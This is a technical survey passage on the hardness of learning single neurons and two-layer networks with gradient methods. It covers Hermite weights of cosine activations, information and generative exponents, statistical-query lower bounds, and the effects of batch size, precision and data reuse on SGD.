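The Hermite polynomials are the natural building blocks for functions of a Gaussian variable. The first four are

h₀(z) = 1, h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

For a standard Gaussian Z, E[h_j(Z)h_k(Z)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. An activation σ with finite E[σ(Z)²] is a sum of terms c_k h_k(z), where c_k = E[σ(Z)h_k(Z)]. The squares c_k² add up to E[σ(Z)²], so we can think of c_k² as the weight of σ at degree k.

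Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models*, calculate these coefficients for the cosine. Multiplying the Gaussian density by e^(αz) moves its centre to α and rescales it, which gives

E[h_k(Z)e^(αZ)] = e^(α²/2) E[h_k(Z + α)] = e^(α²/2) α^k/√k!.

This formula also holds for complex α. Setting α = iγ and taking the real part shows that c_k is zero for odd k, and that for even k

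c_k² = e^(−γ²) γ^(2k)/k!.

These are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean γ², restricted to even numbers. The Poisson distribution has standard deviation γ, so most of the cosine's weight is on degrees that differ from γ² by at most a few multiples of γ.

| γ | Weight at degree 2 | Heaviest degree above 0 | Weight at that degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.13 |
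| 5 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 24 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 100 | 0.04 |

A learner can use the degree-2 part to find v because the matrix E[y(xxᵀ − I)] equals √2·c₂vvᵀ, which determines v up to its sign. This matrix is easy to estimate at γ = 1. At γ = 5, detecting a correlation whose square is 4 × 10⁻⁹ takes more than 10⁸ examples, and at γ = 10 detecting the correlation takes more than 10³⁹.

Using higher degrees doesn't solve the problem. At γ = 10 there is plenty of weight around degree 100, but in 100 dimensions there are about 5 × 10⁵⁸ monomials of that degree, and the learner has no information about which combination of them to look for.

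The weights also explain the plateau in the cosine's loss landscape. If w and v are unit vectors with inner product m, then E[h_k(⟨w, x⟩)h_k(⟨v, x⟩)] = m^k. For large k, this expectation is tiny unless w is very close to v or −v.

### The information exponent

For an activation that stays fixed as d grows, the degree of its first non-zero Hermite coefficient determines how many examples SGD needs. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call this degree the information exponent. It is the smallest k ≥ 1 with c_k ≠ 0. They study online SGD, which uses each example only once, and they keep w at unit length. When the learner uses the same activation as the target, the population loss is

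2Σ_k c_k²(1 − m^k),

plus the variance of any noise in the labels.

A random starting point's inner product with v, m, is about 1/√d, up to sign. When m is this small, the first non-zero term dominates the loss, and its slope is proportional to m^(k−1). Each step of size η/d therefore increases m by about (η/d)m^(k−1), ignoring constants. For k = 1, the increase doesn't depend on m. For k = 2, it is proportional to m, so m grows exponentially and becomes substantial in only about log d times as many steps as for k = 1. For k ≥ 3, the first steps make so little progress that reaching a substantial m takes about d^(k/2)/η steps.

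Sampling noise increases the number of steps needed. Over T steps, the random errors in m accumulate to about η√T/d. They must stay below the starting value 1/√d, so η can be at most about √(d/T). Substituting the largest such η into T = d^(k/2)/η gives T = d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that online SGD fails with far fewer examples than the number in the table. They also prove that, with suitable step sizes, it succeeds with more examples than that number, by at most a factor of order log² d. If k is odd, success also requires the starting point to have a positive inner product with v, which happens half the time.

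| Activation | Information exponent | Examples needed | At d = 1,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | 1 | d | 10³ |
| z², cos(γz) with γ fixed | 2 | d log d | 7 × 10³ |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 10⁶ |
| h₁₀ | 10 | d⁹ | 10²⁷ |

Subtracting 3z from z³ is a small change to the activation, but it removes the degree-1 part and raises the exponent from 1 to 3. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD from random starting points on 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. For both activations, SGD used almost all of the examples to reach a substantial correlation with v. When they started SGD at m = 0.5, it converged quickly in both cases.

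These results cover every fixed, non-constant activation whose derivative grows at most polynomially, including periodic ones. Each has a non-zero Hermite coefficient at some degree that doesn't depend on d, so online SGD can learn it from polynomially many Gaussian examples, though the polynomial may be large, such as d⁹. A lower bound exponential in d therefore requires an activation that changes as d grows.

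The information exponent alone doesn't reflect this change, because it depends on which coefficient is the first to be non-zero, not on that coefficient's size. It is 2 for both cos z and cos(10z), although their degree-2 weights differ by a factor of 10³⁹. The theorems allow the activation to vary with d only if the first non-zero coefficient stays above a positive constant. The cosine violates this condition as γ grows, because its weight at every fixed degree tends to zero.

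### The threshold at √(log d)

The factor e^(−γ²) in the Hermite weights separates three ranges of frequency. If γ is constant, the degree-2 weight is constant too, and the resources needed for learning are polynomial in d.

If γ = √(a ln d) for a constant a, then e^(−γ²) = d^(−a). The degree-2 weight is then polynomially small in d, so polynomially many examples are enough to detect it, but the degree of that polynomial grows with a. When d = 1,000, setting a = 1 gives γ = 2.6 and a weight of 0.02, while setting a = 4 gives γ = 5.3 and a weight of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

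If γ = d^a for a constant a > 0, then e^(−γ²) = e^(−d^(2a)), so the weight at any fixed degree is exponentially small in a power of d. The degrees with substantial weight are around d^(2a), where there are too many polynomials to search.

There is also a range between the last two. At γ = ln d, for example, e^(γ²) equals d^(ln d), which grows faster than any fixed power of d but slower than exponentially. For d = 1,000, it is about 10²¹.

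The argument so far covers only correlations between the label and functions of the input. A general SQ algorithm can also transform the label, which for some targets reveals a direction that correlations miss. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) shows that transforming the label doesn't help with a fast cosine. The label determines γ⟨v, x⟩ up to its sign and a multiple of 2π, so given the label, ⟨v, x⟩ must lie in one of two sets of evenly spaced points, each with a spacing of 2π/γ.

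If the spacing is small, the averages of low-degree polynomials over these points nearly equal their averages over a Gaussian. For instance, the sum of the standard Gaussian density over all integers is 1.000000005, while its integral is 1. The discrepancy shrinks like exp(−Ω(γ²)), so low-degree averages contain almost no information about v, whatever function of the label the learner uses.

Their theorem applies when γ exceeds a fixed power of d, with a known amount of Gaussian noise inside the cosine. An SQ algorithm that achieves vanishing error must make either a number of queries exponential in some power of d or a query with tolerance at most exp(−d^b). If γ is of order d^a, b can be any number below both 2a and 1/10. The cap of 1/10 makes the theorem much weaker numerically than Shamir's bound for gradients. Even at d = 10⁶, exp(−d^0.1) is about 0.02, so the result is mainly informative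 about growth rates.

The same threshold appears in a hardness result for all polynomial-time algorithms. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) reduces a lattice-based problem to learning a cosine neuron with small adversarial noise in its labels. The reduction works for any frequency that grows faster than √(log d). However, there is evidence that the lattice-based problem is hard only for frequencies of at least 4π√d in the notation used here, so the cryptographic result doesn't cover the frequencies in between.

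### A Lipschitz activation with a unit target

In *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) state a version of the periodic lower bound with no condition on the frequency. The activation σ is periodic and 1-Lipschitz (its slope is never steeper than 1), and the target is σ(⟨v, x⟩) for a uniformly random unit vector v. Citing Shamir's Theorem 3, they say that for Gaussian inputs the gradient variance is at most of order exp(−d).

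This is false for a fixed period. The function cos z is 1-Lipschitz and periodic. If the learner trains cos(⟨w, x⟩) on half the squared loss, then at a unit vector w the part of the gradient that depends on v is

e⁻¹(w cosh m − v sinh m), with m = ⟨w, v⟩.

Since m² is 1/d on average, the variance of this expression is about e⁻²/d. At d = 100 that is 0.0014, whereas exp(−100) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The function cos z has information exponent 2, so online SGD learns it from little more than d log d examples.

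The discrepancy comes from a change of units. Theorem 3 fixes the period at 1 and allows the target vector to be long. A target vector of length 1 with period p corresponds to a target vector of length 1/p in the theorem, and the bound for Gaussian inputs becomes exp(−c·min{d, 1/p²}). This bound is exponentially small in d only if the period shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

A 1-Lipschitz function with a short period p can't vary much, though, because it has a maximum and a minimum within p/2 of each other, so its values differ by at most p/2. Predicting the constant halfway between these extremes is off by at most p/4, which gives a squared error of at most p²/16. With p = 1/√d, this bound is 1/(16d), or about 0.0006 at d = 100, and the constant achieves it without any learning.

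Consequently, reaching a fixed error ε with these activations is not exponentially hard in d. If the period p is at most 4√ε, a constant function has error at most ε. If p is larger, the activation completes fewer than 1/(4√ε) oscillations per unit of distance, however large d is, and Theorem 3 gives no bound that improves with d.

One correct version of the claim drops the Lipschitz condition and uses an activation such as cos(√d·z), which keeps its full amplitude but has a slope of up to √d. The gradient variance is then exponentially small in d, and the best constant predictor has a squared error of about ½.

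The other version keeps the Lipschitz condition but requires an error that shrinks with d. For a sine wave with slope at most 1 and period 1/√d, the best constant has an error of about 1/(79d). An efficient learner, meaning one that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, would have to reach half that error in polynomial time. A gradient method can't do this if the errors in its gradients are only polynomially small. The definition of weak learning used by Song, Zadik and Bruna also handles small amplitudes correctly, because it requires the learner to beat the best constant by at least an inverse-polynomial amount in d.

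Yehudai and Shamir's broader conclusion therefore holds in a modified form. A Lipschitz activation does not guarantee efficient learning when the activation may change with d and the required error may shrink. This supports their decision to assume a monotone activation instead.

They also point out that the activation needs to be periodic only on a long enough segment around zero, which is correct once the period is short enough. For Gaussian inputs, ⟨v, x⟩ lies outside the range from −√(2d) to √(2d) with probability at most exp(−d). A zigzag of period 1/√d across that range has about 6d corners, so a two-layer network of about 6d ReLUs can produce it.

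### Sums of cosine units

At low frequencies, there are efficient algorithms even for a whole layer of cosine units. Diakonikolas and Kane consider targets of the form

F(x) = a₁cos(γ⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + a_k cos(γ⟨v_k, x⟩),

where the vᵢ are unknown unit vectors and the aᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Their algorithm uses tensors, which extend matrices to more than two indices. The tensor v^(⊗t) has one entry for every product of t coordinates of v. Averaging the label times the degree-t Hermite polynomials of x gives

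T_t = c_t(a₁v₁^(⊗t) + … + a_k v_k^(⊗t)).

Dividing by c_t leaves the weighted sum of tensor powers. With these sums up to a high enough degree n, the learner could reconstruct F as a polynomial, up to a small remainder.

A tensor with t indices has d^t entries, which at d = 100 and t = 10 is 10²⁰ numbers, too many to write down. But the sum has only k terms, so it lies in a space of at most k dimensions. The algorithm finds a compressed description of this space and uses it to compute the inner products needed for predictions, without listing the entries. Its output is a polynomial in compressed form, so the learner is improper.

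The cost depends on the Hermite weights in two ways. The degree n must be high enough to include nearly all of the weight, which for a cosine means about γ² + log(1/ε). The even coefficients up to degree 2n must also not be too small, because dividing by a small c_t magnifies the sampling error. For the cosine, the result is a running time of 2^O(γ²) times a polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. (The paper's corollary prints 1/γ² in the exponent in place of γ², but the coefficients in its own proof give γ², which also agrees with the lower bound it cites.)

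This running time is polynomial when γ is at most of order √(log(dk/ε)), so the threshold is the same for k cosine units as for one. Above the threshold, SQ algorithms cannot avoid the exponential dependence on γ² even for a single unit, within the limits of the known lower bound.

The algorithm needs the output weights aᵢ to be non-negative, because terms with opposite signs could cancel in the even-order tensors it uses to find the space. It can handle units with a phase shift, cos(γz + θ), unless θ is close to a multiple of π/2. At θ = π/2, for instance, the cosine becomes a sine, whose even coefficients are all zero.

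### Other symmetric input distributions

Hermite polynomials suit Gaussian inputs, but much of this analysis depends only on symmetry under rotation. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that depend on one unknown direction when the inputs have any spherically symmetric distribution. The paper splits each input into its length and direction, and expands functions of the direction in spherical harmonics, the counterpart of Hermite polynomials on a sphere. There are about d^ℓ independent harmonics of degree ℓ.

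Let s_ℓ measure how much the label and the length of the input together reveal about the degree-ℓ part. For ℓ ≥ 2, an algorithm that uses only this part needs about d^(ℓ/2)/s_ℓ examples and about d^ℓ/s_ℓ time. The best degree is the one that requires the fewest examples or the shortest running time, and Joshi and colleagues give algorithms that achieve either optimum. The lower bounds cover SQ algorithms and methods based on low-degree polynomials. Unlike in the theory of the information exponent, s_ℓ may shrink as d grows, so the formulas show the tradeoff between a weak signal at low degree and a large search space at high degree.

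A single algorithm can't always minimize both the number of examples and the running time. Joshi and colleagues construct a target for which the method that needs the fewest examples uses about d⁵ of them and takes time d¹⁰, while the fastest method takes time d⁸ but uses d⁶ examples. For Gaussian inputs, one method can minimize both.

The length of the input affects the running time even though it contains no information about v. For Gaussian inputs, Joshi and colleagues use the generative exponent k\*, which is like the information exponent except that the learner may first apply any function to the label. For k\* > 1, the optimal running time is about d^(k\*/2 + 1), but rescaling all the inputs to the same length before training raises this to d^k\*. At d = 1,000 and k\* = 4, that is an increase from 10⁹ to 10¹² steps. Online SGD makes almost no use of the length, which explains why it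 is slower than the best methods on Gaussian data. Averaging the loss over a sphere around each weight vector corrects this by emphasising harmonics of degree 1 and 2.

A periodic target can stop being hard to learn when the inputs vary in length. Suppose that γ = 10 and that 99% of the inputs are standard Gaussian, while the other 1% are Gaussian vectors one-tenth as long. On the short inputs, the target oscillates as slowly as a cosine of frequency 1 does on standard Gaussian inputs, so its degree-2 weight is 0.18, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ on the standard Gaussian inputs alone. In high dimensions the learner can recognise the short inputs by their length and train only on them, which takes about 100 times as many examples as learning cos(⟨v, x⟩). Shamir's theorem also covers mixtures of Gaussians, but only if the target oscillates quickly relative to the width of every component, and the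 narrow component here violates that condition.

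## Do the bounds apply to stochastic gradient descent as it is actually run?

Shamir's Theorem 4 and the statistical query (SQ) bounds don't apply directly to SGD, because they let an adversary choose the error in each gradient, up to a tolerance. SGD computes the exact gradient on a random example, so its error is the difference between that gradient and the average over all examples. This error is usually far larger than the tolerance, but it averages to zero, and it depends on the data, so it can contain information about the target function. With parities, for instance, the average gradient reveals almost nothing about the target, but about d labelled examples are enough to find it by Gaussian elimination.

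*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives a simpler problem for which an SQ bound makes the wrong prediction. The inputs are random vectors of d signs, and the label is one unknown coordinate, y = x_i. The product y·x_j is a random sign for every j except i, where it is always 1. With d = 1,000, twenty examples identify i with probability about 99.9%. But the average of the vector yx/√d has length 1/√d, or about 0.03, so an oracle with a larger tolerance may return zero. An SQ algorithm that uses vector queries with tolerance τ needs at least τ²d/2 of them, whereas SGD on a suitable sparse network needs only about log d steps.

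The wrong prediction comes from measuring the error by the length of the whole vector, as in Theorem 4. If each average of y·x_j had its own tolerance of ¼, one vector of answers would be enough to identify i.

For full gradients, at least, hardness also holds when the noise is random instead of adversarial. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, proves that gradient descent fails on random parities if each step adds Gaussian noise with variance at least 2^(−d/10). For large enough d, the theorem covers any network of polynomial size and up to 2^(d/10) steps. At d = 300, that is about a billion steps with a noise variance of about 10⁻⁹. The proof compares training on parity labels with training on random labels. The average gradients differ so little that the noise hides the difference.

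This argument weakens as batches shrink, because two unrelated parities can appear correlated by chance on a small sample. For batches of m examples, the bound on the learner's advantage over guessing contains a term of order m^(−1/4), so the bound is useless when each batch is a single example.

### Batch size and precision

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, split the tolerance into sampling error and rounding error. In their model, SGD averages the gradient over a fresh batch of b examples, with every entry clipped to between −1 and 1, and rounds the average to a multiple of ρ. An adversary decides the unclear cases. The sampling error is random, with size about 1/√b, and the rounding error is adversarial, with size about ρ.

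If b is well above log(d)/ρ², the sampling error is smaller than the rounding error, and SGD can do no more than an SQ algorithm. If b is below 1/(8ρ), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. The paper leaves the range in between open. The two values of ρ below are roughly the precision of 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers of size 1:

| Precision ρ | SGD can imitate any learner | SGD is no stronger than SQ |
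|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | b below 128 | b well above 10⁶ |
| 2⁻²⁴ | b below 2 million | b well above 3 × 10¹⁴ |

Rounding therefore can't justify the adversary at ordinary batch sizes. The justification is even weaker for floating-point numbers, which are more closely spaced near zero than this fixed grid.

Precision matters so much because a learner can extract a complete example from sufficiently precise answers. If a query takes only the values 0 and 1, its average over a batch of four examples is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, so an answer with an error below ⅛ reveals exactly how many of the four satisfy the query. The learner first asks how many examples in a batch have a first bit of 1, and sets its own first bit to 1 with probability equal to that fraction. It then takes a fresh batch and chooses a second bit in the same way, counting only examples whose first bit matches its own. It continues bit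 by bit until only one example in a batch matches all the bits chosen so far. The learner can then use counts to find the rest of that example, including its label.

Extracting one example this way takes about d batches on average. Even without SGD's randomness, gradient descent on a fixed training set of m examples can imitate any learner that uses m examples, provided that ρ is below 1/(8m).

### A network that runs another algorithm

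To imitate another learner, the network has to use its weights as memory. Take the model f(x) = 1 − w·q(x), where w is a single weight and q is a query. At w = 0 it predicts 1 for every input, so an example labelled 1 has no loss and doesn't change the weight. With loss ½(f(x) − y)² and step size 1, one gradient step sets w to the batch average of q(x), with examples labelled 1 counted as zero. The weight now stores the answer to a query about the examples labelled 0. The rest of the network is a circuit that reads the stored answers, computes the next query and connects it to an unused weight. Since a network of polynomial size can carry out any efficient computation, training this network can amount to running Gaussian elimination.

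Abbe and Sandon had already proved such a result for batches of one example. The network's starting weights don't depend on the target, and the method tolerates small errors in every update. SGD doesn't update the weights when the network already predicts the label correctly, which would give the simulated learner a biased selection of examples. The construction uses extra random bits to correct this bias.

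Abbe and colleagues don't think that modern deep learning works like this. The network needs a special design and very particular starting weights, which contain the program for the other learner, and SGD only executes that program. They suggest looking for mild restrictions on the starting weights that would exclude such constructions, and cite evidence that even requiring the initial output to be close to zero changes what gradient methods can learn.

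So no theorem can show that SGD fails to learn parities on every network of polynomial size. A lower bound for SGD with single examples and no added noise must restrict the network, the starting weights, or both.

### The generative exponent

The correlational (CSQ) bounds have a further weakness, which is that small changes to training can take gradient methods outside the correlational model. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and the label is y = z³ − 3z, where z = ⟨v, x⟩ and v is an unknown unit vector. The information exponent is 3, so online SGD needs about d² examples. But

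y − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)²,

so y is greater than 2 exactly when z is. A learner can keep only the examples with labels above 2, which are about 2.3% of the total, and average their inputs. The expected average is 2.37v. With d = 1,000 and 44,000 examples, about 1,000 remain, and the random error in their average has length about 1. The result has a correlation of about 0.92 with v, while d² would be a million examples.

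*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k\* as the lowest information exponent that can be achieved by replacing the label y with a transformed label T(y) of finite mean square. Equivalently, k\* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[h_k(z) | y] is nonzero with positive probability over y, where h_k is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. In the example, the transformation that outputs 1 when y > 2 and 0 otherwise lowers the exponent from 3 to 1, so k\* = 1.

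Non-constant polynomials have k\* = 2 if they are even and k\* = 1 otherwise. Other functions can be harder. For y = z²exp(−z²), k\* is 4. A typical value of y corresponds to two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given y, each has probability proportional to 1/|z² − 1|, so the average of z² − 1 is zero. The degree-2 part is therefore useless however the learner transforms the label, and the odd-degree parts vanish by symmetry.

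For k\* ≥ 2, an SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries needs about d^(k\*/2) examples, by the usual conversion of tolerance into sample size. Damian and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that matches this bound, while exhaustive search needs only about d examples. For d = 1,000 and k\* = 4, the efficient algorithm needs about a million examples and exhaustive search about a thousand. However, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that very noisy labels can create a large gap even where the generative exponent implies none.

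### Changing the loss or using an example twice

Gradient descent can transform labels without a preprocessing step. When a network's output f(x) is close to zero, the gradient of the fourth-power loss ¼(f(x) − y)⁴ is approximately −y³∇f(x), whereas the gradient of the squared loss is approximately a multiple of −y∇f(x). For y = z³ − 3z, E[yz] is 0 but E[y³z] is 324, so v can be detected at degree 1 by switching from the squared loss to the fourth-power loss.

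Using the same example for two consecutive steps has a similar effect, even if the loss stays correlational. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, explain this with a single neuron that starts at w = 0 and maximises the average of y·σ(⟨w, x⟩). If σ′(t) = 1 + t², the first step of size η sets w to ηyx. The second step on the same example adds

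ηyσ′(ηy‖x‖²)x = η(y + c²y³)x, where c = η‖x‖².

Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step size of 1/d makes c about 1. The update now contains y³, because the neuron's weighted sum depends on the label used in the first step. If the second example were new, the weighted sum would contain no information about that example's label.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with a single ReLU neuron, 5,000 input dimensions and batches of 15,000 examples. For the target z³ − 3z, the neuron was clearly correlated with v after two steps on the same batch, but it learned nothing when trained on fresh batches. This result contradicted a conjecture that reusing data could not improve on the CSQ bound. Neither method learned the degree-4 Hermite polynomial within a fixed number of steps. That polynomial is even,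 so every function of its label is also even and uncorrelated with z.

Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches can learn any polynomial of ⟨v, x⟩ from a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the degree. Their algorithm trains the layers separately, gives neurons randomly chosen polynomial activations and partly reverses each pair of steps to keep training stable. In their experiment, however, an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 neurons also learned z³ − 3z from roughly d examples when training reused them. Online SGD didn't find the direction v even with about d² examples.

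### Can a network reach the SQ limit?

For k\* > 2, the method of Lee and colleagues needs about d^(k\*−1) examples, more than the SQ bound of d^(k\*/2). As with online SGD, the difficulty comes at the start of training, when the signal in the average gradient is weak compared with the random error.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, close this gap up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm makes many randomly perturbed copies of each neuron's weight vector and averages the copies' gradients on the same examples. The copies point in almost perpendicular directions. If the activation has no Hermite components below degree k\*, much of the random error cancels, and its mean square falls by a factor of about d^((k\*−1)/2). Each copy keeps only a share of about d^(−1/4) of the original vector, and this weaker signal raises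 the number of examples by a factor of √d. The total is

d^(k\*−1) · √d / d^((k\*−1)/2) = d^(k\*/2).

In a simulation with z²exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted for k\* = 4.

A two-layer network can reach the SQ limit, but only with a training method designed for the purpose. The method requires knowing k\* in advance, though not the target function itself. The general version uses the degree-k\* Hermite polynomial as the activation and a specially constructed random loss. It also requires a lot of computation. At d = 1,000 and k\* = 4, ignoring logarithmic factors, it uses about 3 × 10⁷ copies of each neuron and computes about 3 × 10¹³ gradients. The algorithm of Damian and colleagues, which doesn't train a network, takes about 10⁹ steps.

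### Lower bounds for standard SGD

Barzilai and Shamir prove lower bounds for SGD that don't assume an oracle, added noise or a constraint on the length of the weights. Each step uses one new example. The target depends on the input only through p unknown directions, where p is much smaller than the input dimension d. The learner's first layer computes m weighted sums of the input, and the rest of the network can have any architecture, as long as the loss satisfies certain conditions on its derivatives.

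The inputs must have mean zero, light tails and a nearly constant length, as standard Gaussian vectors and random sign vectors do. The starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance 1/d, a standard choice. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the weighted sums must be bounded. The learning rate can be as large as about 1/√(md), ignoring logarithmic factors and the condition number defined below.

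The proof treats training as a random walk. For one neuron, step t changes the weights by −ηa_t x_t, where a_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum. If a_t were always 1 and the inputs were Gaussian, then after T steps the weights would have moved a distance of about η√(Td), with a component of about η√T along any fixed direction. The correlation of this movement with the target direction would therefore stay around 1/√d. A signal of size ψ in the average gradient would add at most ηTψ to the movement in the target direction, which would exceed the random component only after about 1/ψ² steps.

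In real training, a_t depends on the example and on all earlier steps, and a few huge updates could dominate the walk. The gradient condition number κ measures this risk. For one neuron, κ is the square of the upper bound on |a_t| divided by the smallest mean square of a_t during training. The general theorem shows that if κ is moderate, the first layer's alignment with the target directions stays at about √(κmp/d), up to logarithms, for around 1/ψ² steps, where ψ is the largest average gradient possible at that level of alignment.

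Barzilai and Shamir apply this to the target sin(⟨u, x⟩) with Gaussian inputs and ‖u‖ = √d. The learner is a sum of m neurons trained on the correlation loss −y·f(x), with a learning rate of at most 1/d. The average gradient is exponentially small in d as long as the neurons are not aligned with u. With probability at least 1 − 2m·exp(−d^(1/3)), the change in the loss therefore stays exponentially small relative to the size of the neurons' outputs for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds for networks of any polynomial width, even if the activation is the sine.

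At a moderate dimension such as d = 1,000, exp(d^(1/3)) is only about 22,000 steps, though at d = 10⁶ it is about 10⁴³. The exponent ⅓ can be replaced by any number below ½, and the theorem requires d to exceed an unspecified constant.

The activation's slope must be bounded, and its mean squared slope must stay above a positive constant for Gaussian inputs of every scale. ReLU, GELU and softplus satisfy both conditions. The paper also lists the sigmoid, but a sigmoid is almost flat away from zero, so its mean squared slope tends to zero as the weights grow. It satisfies the second condition only while the weights remain bounded.

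A second application shows that the information exponent k also limits standard SGD. For a fixed, bounded target with one hidden direction, two-layer networks need about d^(k−1) examples when k ≥ 2, up to logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues had proved this bound for weights of unit length and, in Barzilai and Shamir's account, learning rates below about d^(−k/2). The new theorem allows learning rates up to about 1/√(dk). At d = 1,000 and k = 4, this raises the maximum learning rate from about 10⁻⁶ to about 0.016.

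The same rate applies to deep networks under two further conditions: the dimension d must exceed a multiple of m², and κ must stay bounded. Barzilai and Shamir prove the bound on κ only for two-layer networks. In the artificial networks that learn parities, κ is infinite because some neurons have gradients that vanish during training. Whether κ can become large in more ordinary networks is an open question.

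None of these theorems covers stochastic gradient descent that reuses examples. Reuse makes a large difference when the activation is z³ − 3z, but probably much less when it is a rapidly oscillating cosine, because transforming the labels doesn't help a statistical query (SQ) algorithm in that case.

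## Are networks of ordinary ReLU or sigmoid units hard to learn on Gaussian inputs?

A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron is easy to learn from Gaussian inputs. Both activations have information exponent 1, so online SGD needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the input dimension d. But a two-layer network can subtract units as well as add them, so its output can oscillate or its units can cancel. The lower bounds for ordinary two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs all rely on this subtraction.

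### A wave built from sigmoids

In 2017, Song and colleagues built a nearly periodic function from sigmoids of sharpness s, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−sz)). One rising and one falling sigmoid make a bump:

ψ(z) = σ(z + 1/s) + σ(1/s − z) − 1.

The bump peaks at z = 0 and fades within a few multiples of 1/s. Adding copies spaced 4/s apart gives a wave φ(z). The target is φ applied to the sum of the coordinates in an unknown set S, so the learner has to find S, as when learning parities.

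Four ReLUs make a triangular bump instead:

max{0, sz + 1} − max{0, sz} + max{0, 1 − sz} − max{0, −sz} − 1.

This equals 1 at z = 0 and 0 wherever |z| ≥ 1/s, so the ReLU wave ranges from 0 to 1. The sigmoid bumps overlap so much at this spacing that their wave only varies between about 0.45 and 0.55, but that range doesn't shrink as d grows.

To see why the wave hides S, suppose two sets S and T each contain half of the coordinates and share about half of those. Once the shared coordinates are fixed, the remaining parts of the two sums are independent. If each remaining part spreads over many periods of the wave, the average of φ hardly depends on the shared part, so the two targets are almost uncorrelated. Song and colleagues prove that their correlation is at most of order 1/(s²d).

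Their Theorem 1.1 applies when the coordinates are independent draws from any log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) with variance 1, such as a Gaussian or uniform distribution. The hard networks have O(s√d log(λsd)) sigmoid units, and an SQ algorithm needs 2^Ω(d)/(λs²) queries to learn them even weakly. This bound holds for λ-Lipschitz queries, whose value changes at most λ times as much as the label does, and for an oracle whose answers are only as accurate as averages over t random examples, where t is of order s²d. Weak learning here means beating the best constant prediction by 1/√t.

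Song and colleagues tested the prediction that learning fails once s√d is large enough. They generated 50,000 training examples in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, and trained ReLU and sigmoid networks with one, two or four hidden layers of 4d to 8d units. They varied the learning rate and batch size and reported the best test error. Once s√d reached about 5, no network did better than a constant prediction.

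The Hermite weights of a cosine also predict failure at s√d = 5. The period of the wave is then 0.8√d, and the sum of half the coordinates has standard deviation 0.71√d, which corresponds to a frequency of γ ≈ 5.6. At this frequency, a cosine has a degree-2 weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and detecting such a weak signal takes far more than 50,000 examples.

### Do larger batches help?

Goel and colleagues object that Theorem 1.1 does not cover gradient descent with large batches. With s = 1 and d = 100, and ignoring constants, it covers answers about as accurate as averages over 100 examples. A batch of 10,000 gives answers ten times as accurate. Sharper units raise t, but the resulting networks look less ordinary. Song and colleagues had already argued that practitioners seldom use large batches. They also point out that a learner with larger batches would still need about t examples, even though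 the target network has only about √t parameters.

For Gaussian inputs, the restriction on t comes mostly from the generality of the proof. Suppose that s = 1, d = 100, and S and T each contain 50 coordinates and share 25. The main component of the wave is a cosine of frequency π/2, and averaging over the unshared coordinates reduces the correlation between the two cosines to

exp(−25(π/2)²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁷.

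The general bound is only 1/(s²d) = 0.01. Ten thousand examples would therefore not reveal S either.

Larger batches may matter more for a variant of the construction. All hidden neurons in the wave network have parallel weight vectors, a case that many learning algorithms exclude. Song and colleagues therefore add a little Gaussian noise to the weights, which makes the weight matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value) polynomial in d, s and λ. Tensor methods can learn certain networks in time polynomial in this number. These methods may be able to use the small differences between neurons that the noise introduces, if their averages are accurate enough.

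### Parity signs on ordinary units

Goel and colleagues avoid both large weights and the limit on batch size. Their network depends on a set S of k coordinates and has m = 2^k hidden units, one for every pattern w of k signs:

g_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w)σ(⟨w, x_S⟩/√k), where χ(w) = w₁w₂⋯w_k.

Here x_S contains the coordinates of x in S. The weight vectors have length 1, there are no biases, and the output weights χ(w) are 1 or −1. With two coordinates and ReLUs, the network computes

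(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2 = √2 · sign(x₁x₂) · min{|x₁|, |x₂|},

which is a continuous version of the parity of two signs.

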